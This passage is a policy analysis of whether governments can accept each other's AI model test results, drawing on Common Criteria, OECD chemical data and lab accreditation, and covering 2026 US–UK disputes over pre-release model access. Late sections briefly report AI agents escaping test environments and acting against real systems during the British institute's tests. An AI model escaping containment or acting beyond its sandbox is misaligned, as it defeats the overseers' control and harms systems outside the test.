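Common Criteria works differently because all its members use the same standard. It covers the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards, and the first governments agreed to recognise each other's certificates in 1998. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries, not including China. All 36 accept other members' certificates, and half also issue their own. Britain helped found the arrangement but now only accepts certificates, so a government can rely on foreign tests without running its own testing scheme.

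The standard has seven assurance levels, which show how thoroughly an evaluator has examined a product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members have to recognise only levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the evaluator used a detailed set of requirements that members developed together for that type of product. If a German evaluator certifies a smart card at level 5 without such requirements, other members need only treat the certificate as level 2. The limit probably exists because a deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's own judgement, which other members find hard to check.

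The arrangement also lets a member refuse a certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Governments therefore trust each other least when a failure would do them the most harm, which is discouraging for the prospect of sharing conclusions about AI and biological weapons.

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires its members, mostly rich countries, to accept a foreign chemical safety study if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its principles of good laboratory practice. The OECD has more than 160 test methods and has amended them almost every year. The principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work. The decision applies only to data, so each country still chooses which tests to demand and how to interpret the results. The Canadian regulator in the example would have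 to accept the rat data but could still find the solvent too dangerous for paint.

The OECD's 2019 estimate puts the savings at more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* shows that this figure includes some savings from computer predictions that replace tests, so mutual acceptance may not account for the full amount. The same study estimated that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

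A country outside the OECD can join, but it has to accept other countries' data before they must accept its own. According to the OECD, three experts then visit to evaluate how the country monitors its laboratories. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants this way. OECD members need a successful evaluation too. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Colombia and Iceland among the members that must accept foreign data although other countries don't have to accept theirs.

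China isn't on that list. According to a report on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, China was in talks to join. The report was written when the OECD had 34 members, so it dates from between 2010 and 2016. The talks don't seem to have succeeded.

### Trusting the laboratory

China belongs to an international arrangement for accepting laboratory test results. Many countries have an accreditation body that checks whether laboratories are competent to carry out particular tests. Under the arrangement, set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), these bodies evaluate one another and agree to accept results from each other's accredited laboratories. ILAC lists the Chinese body, CNAS, as a signatory. In January 2026 Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over ILAC's work and launched its own recognition arrangement. ENAC, the Spanish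 accreditation body, estimates that the older accreditation agreements benefited more than 120 countries.

This arrangement can include so many countries because it requires little of them. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can properly measure the lead in a toy. It doesn't set a limit for lead, and an importing government can still ban the toy.

| Arrangement | Since | What members accept | Who writes the requirements | Includes China? |
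|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US agreement | 1998 | Findings that a product meets the rules | Importing side | No |
| Common Criteria | 1998 | Findings, up to a ceiling | Members jointly | No |
| OECD chemicals system | 1981 | Data | OECD for the test methods, each country for the limits | No |
| Laboratory accreditation | 2000 | Results from competent laboratories | International standards for laboratories, each country for the limits | Yes |

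### When a shared word matters

If a tester applies the importing state's written rules, the two governments don't need a common vocabulary, or even a common goal. For example, the EU could require a developer to run a specific simulated attack ten times, with a fixed limit on how much text the model can produce, and report the number of steps completed. Japan's "safety" institute and Britain's "security" institute could both run that test. To accept the result, the EU would need precise instructions and a reason to trust the institute.

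Certificates with different names can also be equivalent. France's CSPN and Germany's BSZ are both quick security certificates for IT products. Under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the two countries recognise each other's certificates because both evaluations take a fixed amount of time and aim for a comparable level of assurance.

Definitions matter much more when countries write a standard together. If they agreed that a model must be "safe", a Chinese evaluator could reasonably check what it says about the Communist Party, while a Japanese one checked whether it was fair. Both could certify the model in good faith, but neither government would learn what it wanted to know from the other's certificate. The Chinese text would probably use *anquan*, which would hide the disagreement. It would be better to use the general words only in the title and to specify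 each harm, the test for it and the limit in the standard itself.

Laws on AI are often vague even about which models they cover. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding laws and rules in their survey don't define general-purpose AI. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, which have less legal force. A foreign laboratory that wanted to test a model to the importing country's rules might not be able to tell whether those rules covered the model.

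Of the four systems with different pass criteria, China's would fit the EU–US approach most easily, because it has a public standard that a laboratory in London could follow. The other three publish no pass mark for a foreign tester to apply. However, China's rules are the ones Western governments would least like to help enforce.

### Three AI results at the border

A hacking score is the easiest AI test result to share because it is data. For example, another government could accept that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and decide for itself whether that is alarming. Along with the score, it would need the exact model version, the test settings and the rule for counting successes.

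Britain and the United States already work closely enough to accept each other's hacking scores. The EU could also use the scores as evidence about whether a developer had set a sensible limit. China and the United States would find it harder to accept each other's scores, because each has an interest in making its own models look good and the other's look bad. A result is more believable when it goes against the interest of the state that reports it. If an American institute found that an American model could break into company networks, China would have little reason to suspect the institute of exaggerating.

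Mutual recognition matters most for closed models, because a government without access to one has only the foreign result to rely on. It matters less for open-weight models, because any government with enough computers can download the model and repeat the test.

A finding about biological misuse is harder to accept because it depends on more judgement. In the British virus-protocol experiment, novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. That ratio could mean that success rose from 5% to about 20%, or from 40% to about 76%. A government that wanted to know how many more people could do this work would need the percentages as well as the ratio. It would also have to agree on who counts as a novice and whether a workable protocol on paper shows a real danger.

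Safeguards also make results harder to compare. If one institute tests a model that answers everything and another tests the version on sale, which refuses dangerous questions, their reports on "biological risk" could disagree. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends that evaluations separate the harm a model is capable of from the risk that remains with its safeguards in place.

The evidence is also dangerous to share, because the test questions and answers could help someone make a weapon. Close allies could exchange it through secure channels and accept each other's findings if they had first agreed on definitions. Other governments would probably get only the conclusion and have to take it on trust. The Common Criteria rules on classified information suggest that many governments would prefer to run their own tests.

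A pass on China's political-content test is almost useless outside China because other governments don't share its definition of an "acceptable" answer. Even a government that cared about some of the same risks, such as discrimination, would learn little from a pass based on an average across all of them. It would need the data, meaning the model's answers to the discrimination questions, so that it could judge them by its own rules.

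China could also accept results from a foreign laboratory that tests chatbots to the Chinese standard, just as an American laboratory tests radios to European rules. The laboratory wouldn't have to agree with the standard. But the European and American governments would have to choose and audit laboratories that check whether chatbots follow the Party's line, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

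| Result | Accept the data? | Accept the finding? | Accept the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking score | Yes between allies, possibly between rivals | Between allies with the same definitions | Unlikely |
| Biological misuse finding | Between close allies, because the material is dangerous | Between close allies with the same definitions | Unlikely |
| Chinese political-content pass | Possibly, for questions on shared concerns such as discrimination | Only by China | Only by China |

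The right-hand column would be mostly empty even if the tests were perfect. Britain's institute makes no release decisions that another state could accept. A government that makes such decisions has to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and a country with many hospitals still running old software might reasonably worry more about hacking than a country with few.

### A result that goes out of date

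Unlike a chemical, an AI model can change overnight after it has been tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The 60-day periods in the EU–US agreement would be far too long for this. A government that accepted a foreign AI test result would need to hear about major updates at once and know whether the tester had repeated the test.

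Companies often sell the same model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can leave its trained model alone and change only the paperwork for each market. If so, a test result from one country would also apply to the model sold in another, unless the developer had retrained the model to satisfy local rules, such as those on political content in China. In that case, a foreign government would need a new test, or at least evidence that the retraining hadn't affected the risk it cared about.

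### Proposals so far

The most direct proposal for recognition comes from a World Internet Conference report led from Beijing and Cambridge. It recommends that countries first compare methods and run joint evaluations, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They would agree on how to classify risks, set up tests and present the results. Contributors include CAICT, one of China's main testers, and the British Standards Institution, but the report doesn't commit any government. It doesn't specify whether "results" means data or findings. China and the West look able to agree on data for some risks, but political content would prevent agreement on findings.

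Neither the international network's guidance on methods nor the British–Canadian plan for recognising good security practices is an agreement between states to accept each other's test results.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of the work, examining whole companies as well as their models, with access to confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These include most of what people mean by either "safety" or "security", so governments could use the same audit without agreeing on a name for it.

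They also propose four assurance levels, somewhat like those in Common Criteria. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at the top two levels. A government might accept a foreign audit at level 2 for an ordinary chatbot and require a higher level for a model intended for army use. Stating the level would be clearer than certifying a model only as "safe" or "secure".

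Private auditors may want to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and restrict moves between auditing and industry. They also propose accrediting auditors and setting up a body to supervise them. Foreign governments need similarly sensible precautions for public institutes, such as the American centre, which has a duty to resist foreign regulation.

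Accreditors could help because they already have an international system, but it covers AI mainly through company procedures. The recognition rules of APAC (2025), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, include an item that was pending ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. Such a certificate can show that a company has someone in charge of AI risks and keeps proper records, but not whether its model can help a novice recover a virus.

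Singapore is well placed to accredit AI testers. It issues Common Criteria certificates and is a full participant in the OECD chemicals system, and its accreditation body, SAC, is a full member of the new global organisation. If SAC accredited laboratories to use Singapore's published methods for testing AI, accreditation bodies abroad could check SAC's work in a familiar way. They would still need a common standard for the tests, and a laboratory that is good at finding hidden instructions in a document may lack the expertise for tests involving viruses.

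Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an international agency check and certify each country's whole system for regulating its most capable models. Countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced AI chips. This resembles the OECD's visits to see how a country monitors its laboratories, but the penalty for failing would be much harsher. The threat of losing access to chips would give importing countries a strong reason to cooperate, but the United States would feel less pressure because it already controls much of the chip trade and has most of the leading developers. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

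EU law doesn't oblige the AI Office to accept a foreign institute's tests of general-purpose models. Article 39 of the AI Act allows something like the 1998 arrangement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can assess those systems. This doesn't cover general-purpose models, which the AI Office can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. A developer could still include a British or American result in the evidence it sends to the Office, which might find the result persuasive or might ignore it and run its own test.

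## Can one government see the models and results that another has tested?

A government needs to see a foreign test result before it can accept it, and it needs access to the model to check it. In June 2026 the United States told its own testing centre to stop publishing assessments, and in September it asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Different vocabulary can't explain these restrictions, because both countries had dropped "safety" from their testers' names more than a year earlier and described the work as a matter of security. It is less clear whether that shared emphasis on security helped cause the restrictions.

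### The September request

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads.

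The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking may find flaws in software that American agencies use, and a government that sees the model first can fix them before anyone else learns of them. But British hospitals and ministries run a lot of the same software, so Britain has the same reason to want early access.

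A senior American official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's record, since the developers' documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists vulnerabilities that the institute found. Perhaps the Americans had looked at each model first.

The only model that Anthropic clearly withheld was Mythos 5.1. Stan reports that the company announced the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to widen access, including to partners abroad. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff didn't have it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this to him. Those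 models were already out when Politico's story appeared, so the British testers could presumably have used the public versions, though too late to get a flaw fixed before launch.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that the British institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Politico's story had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so the original request may have covered more companies than that story suggested.

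The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Reuters had only the Telegraph's account, and Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't responded to its questions when The Straits Times ran the story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By mid-November, however, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were treating it as settled that access had returned "after 17 days".

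The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, but the British testers may have gone without new models for longer. Kelly counted the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It isn't clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. No new restriction seems to have become public by early December, nor does any promise that the White House won't repeat its request.

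The two testing bodies themselves were on good terms, and had published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 two months before the request. But K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so neither body needed the US government's permission to test it.

### The halt to American reports

The United States had already restricted what others could learn from its tests. In June 2026, a week after Executive Order 14409 called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the halt would last while the government put the order into effect. The centre would carry on testing internally and working with other agencies.

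The Journal's sources linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials also disagreed about who should do the work. Some thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and his office later made the request about British testing.

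Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He did not object to secrecy itself, and he praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre. He argued that published findings help American researchers and companies, and that the centre had been showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He mentioned its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had given businesses reason to avoid them.

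Budd also pointed out that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers. This could leave even an American company unsure how the government had judged its model. Allied governments aren't in that group, so they would need a separate arrangement to see the results.

Assessments of Chinese models continued to appear. The centre published its report on GLM-5.2 in July, about a month after the halt, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed later that month. But in August members of Congress were still asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on certain AI systems, which suggests that the halt continued for some American models. Unlike the GLM-5.2 report, the Kimi K3 assessment didn't name American models.

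A foreign government that relied on the centre's public reports would therefore know a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not much about the weaknesses of American ones. It needs more help with the American models, though, because the best of them are closed.

### What a result is worth without its method

Suppose the American government tells Denmark that a new closed model can break into company networks, but keeps the test secret. Denmark can still question the developer, hold off buying the model for government use, and tell hospitals and power companies to install updates sooner. If the warning turns out to be exaggerated, Denmark will have lost some time and money.

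If the Americans reported that the model can't break into company networks, that would be much less useful. The Danes couldn't tell whether the testers had tried for a month with expert help or for an afternoon with a badly written prompt. They also wouldn't know whether the simulated network resembled anything in Denmark.

| What Denmark receives | Can it take precautions? | Can it check the finding? | Can it compare the result with its own tests? |
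|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion only | Yes | No | No |
| Scores and method | Yes | Only the reasoning | Yes |
| Scores, method and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Denmark could partly get around the secrecy by testing several open-weight models itself, then asking the Americans to run their classified test on the same ones. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, the Danes would have some reason to trust the American result for a closed model. This would be limited evidence, because the best closed models are better at hacking than any open-weight model, and a test that works well on mid-range models may work badly on the most capable ones.

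Some secrecy is reasonable even between allied governments, since publishing an exact method for attacking a network would help attackers. But a government can report the number of attempts, the kind of network and the rule for counting a success without revealing the method. The British institute has published roughly that much about "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network.

### Testing by consent

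The British institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the September episode showed that the institute also needs the developer's government not to object.

Access to models was a problem well before the institute changed "safety" to "security" in its name. In 2024, the House of Commons science committee was worried by reports that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, couldn't get some models for pre-deployment testing. According to Computer Weekly, developers had voluntarily agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. Tech Monitor reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that didn't submit its models. Naming might work on a company that is stalling, but it wouldn't have helped in September 2026, when Anthropic was doing what its own government had asked.

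More ambitious proposals would give the institute, or the government, legal powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, and argues that the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing. Ministers have been cautious. In a parliamentary answer in April 2026, Narayan wrote that the government thought regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

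Pressure grew after several incidents that summer in which AI agents got out of their test environments. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent three weeks before the White House's request became public, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Senior officials then appeared before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said they had admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

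Six days after that hearing, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. This route seems better suited to models already in use than to unreleased ones, which have no such customers yet. A month later, the business committee still listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in British law.

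The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants the government to close both gaps and to define which risks are acceptable. A power to demand a model would have limited use without a power to act on the findings.

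Smith worries that new rules would delay model releases in Britain, which has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

The bigger difficulty is that a British law can't override American export controls. In June the Commerce Department used them to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. If it did so again, an American company that obeyed a British demand for an unreleased model could be breaking American law. Britain could threaten to keep the finished model off its market, but British users would then have to go without it. An agreement with the American government would deal with the problem more directly, and Narayan's lobbying seems to have produced an informal one.

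Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest research on ways to verify claims about AI and to trace what agents do, where Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. This research would give the institute something to offer when Washington refuses it early access, but British ministers wouldn't learn from it what the next American model can do.

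### Does "security" lead to secrecy?

One argument against the security framing is that it may discourage governments from sharing what they learn about AI models. Aviation investigators publish crash reports so that other airlines can avoid the same fault, but a spy agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may keep it secret because publishing it would help an enemy. Similarly, a government that treats a dangerous AI model as a safety problem has a reason to tell other governments what went wrong, while one that treats it as a security problem will be tempted to examine the model before sharing anything.

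American events in 2026 fit that account fairly well. The order that created a classified test has "security" in its title and lets the head of the NSA, a spy agency, decide when developers and researchers may see the assessments. The centre that had been publishing assessments belongs to a standards agency, and it lost influence to officials whose job is cyber defence. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Safety measures that officials were discussing with companies in August were also secret, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

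The other explanation is that the models became so dangerous that any government would hide the results. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited tests by the British institute which found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown more than fivefold a year. The newest models were well above that trend. Anthropic, which isn't a security agency, had also held Mythos back from the public in April.

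The timing favours this second explanation. The US centre dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 but kept publishing for another year, including two reports on DeepSeek's models. It stopped two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The British case also shows that dropping "safety" from a name doesn't by itself make a tester secretive. Contrary to what the first explanation predicts, the institute shared its results mostly in private while it was called the AI Safety Institute, and published two years of results after it became the AI Security Institute.

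But the models' abilities don't explain how much the Americans hid. The British institute was worried about the same hacking skills and still published scores, though often without naming the models. The abilities don't explain the October reversal either. The White House relented after a minister lobbied, and American models hadn't become less dangerous in 17 days.

Governments have a further reason for caution, whatever name the testing goes by, because sharing an unreleased model means trusting the foreign tester to contain it. Agents in the British institute's own tests had acted against real systems that summer. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped all the relevant work and investigated, and was now limiting internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. The White House didn't give this risk as a reason for its request, although it would have been a better reason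 than the nationality of the companies. The models may be no safer with their developers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that developers couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Security agencies likely became involved because AI models got better at hacking, and then kept more secret than those skills alone required. The important change was in who controlled the results, and it happened while the centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

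According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the British government wants to restrict international information sharing under its cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The restriction may not cover the British institute's test results. If it did, Britain could share them with Canada's AI Safety Institute but not with those of Japan, South Korea or Singapore.
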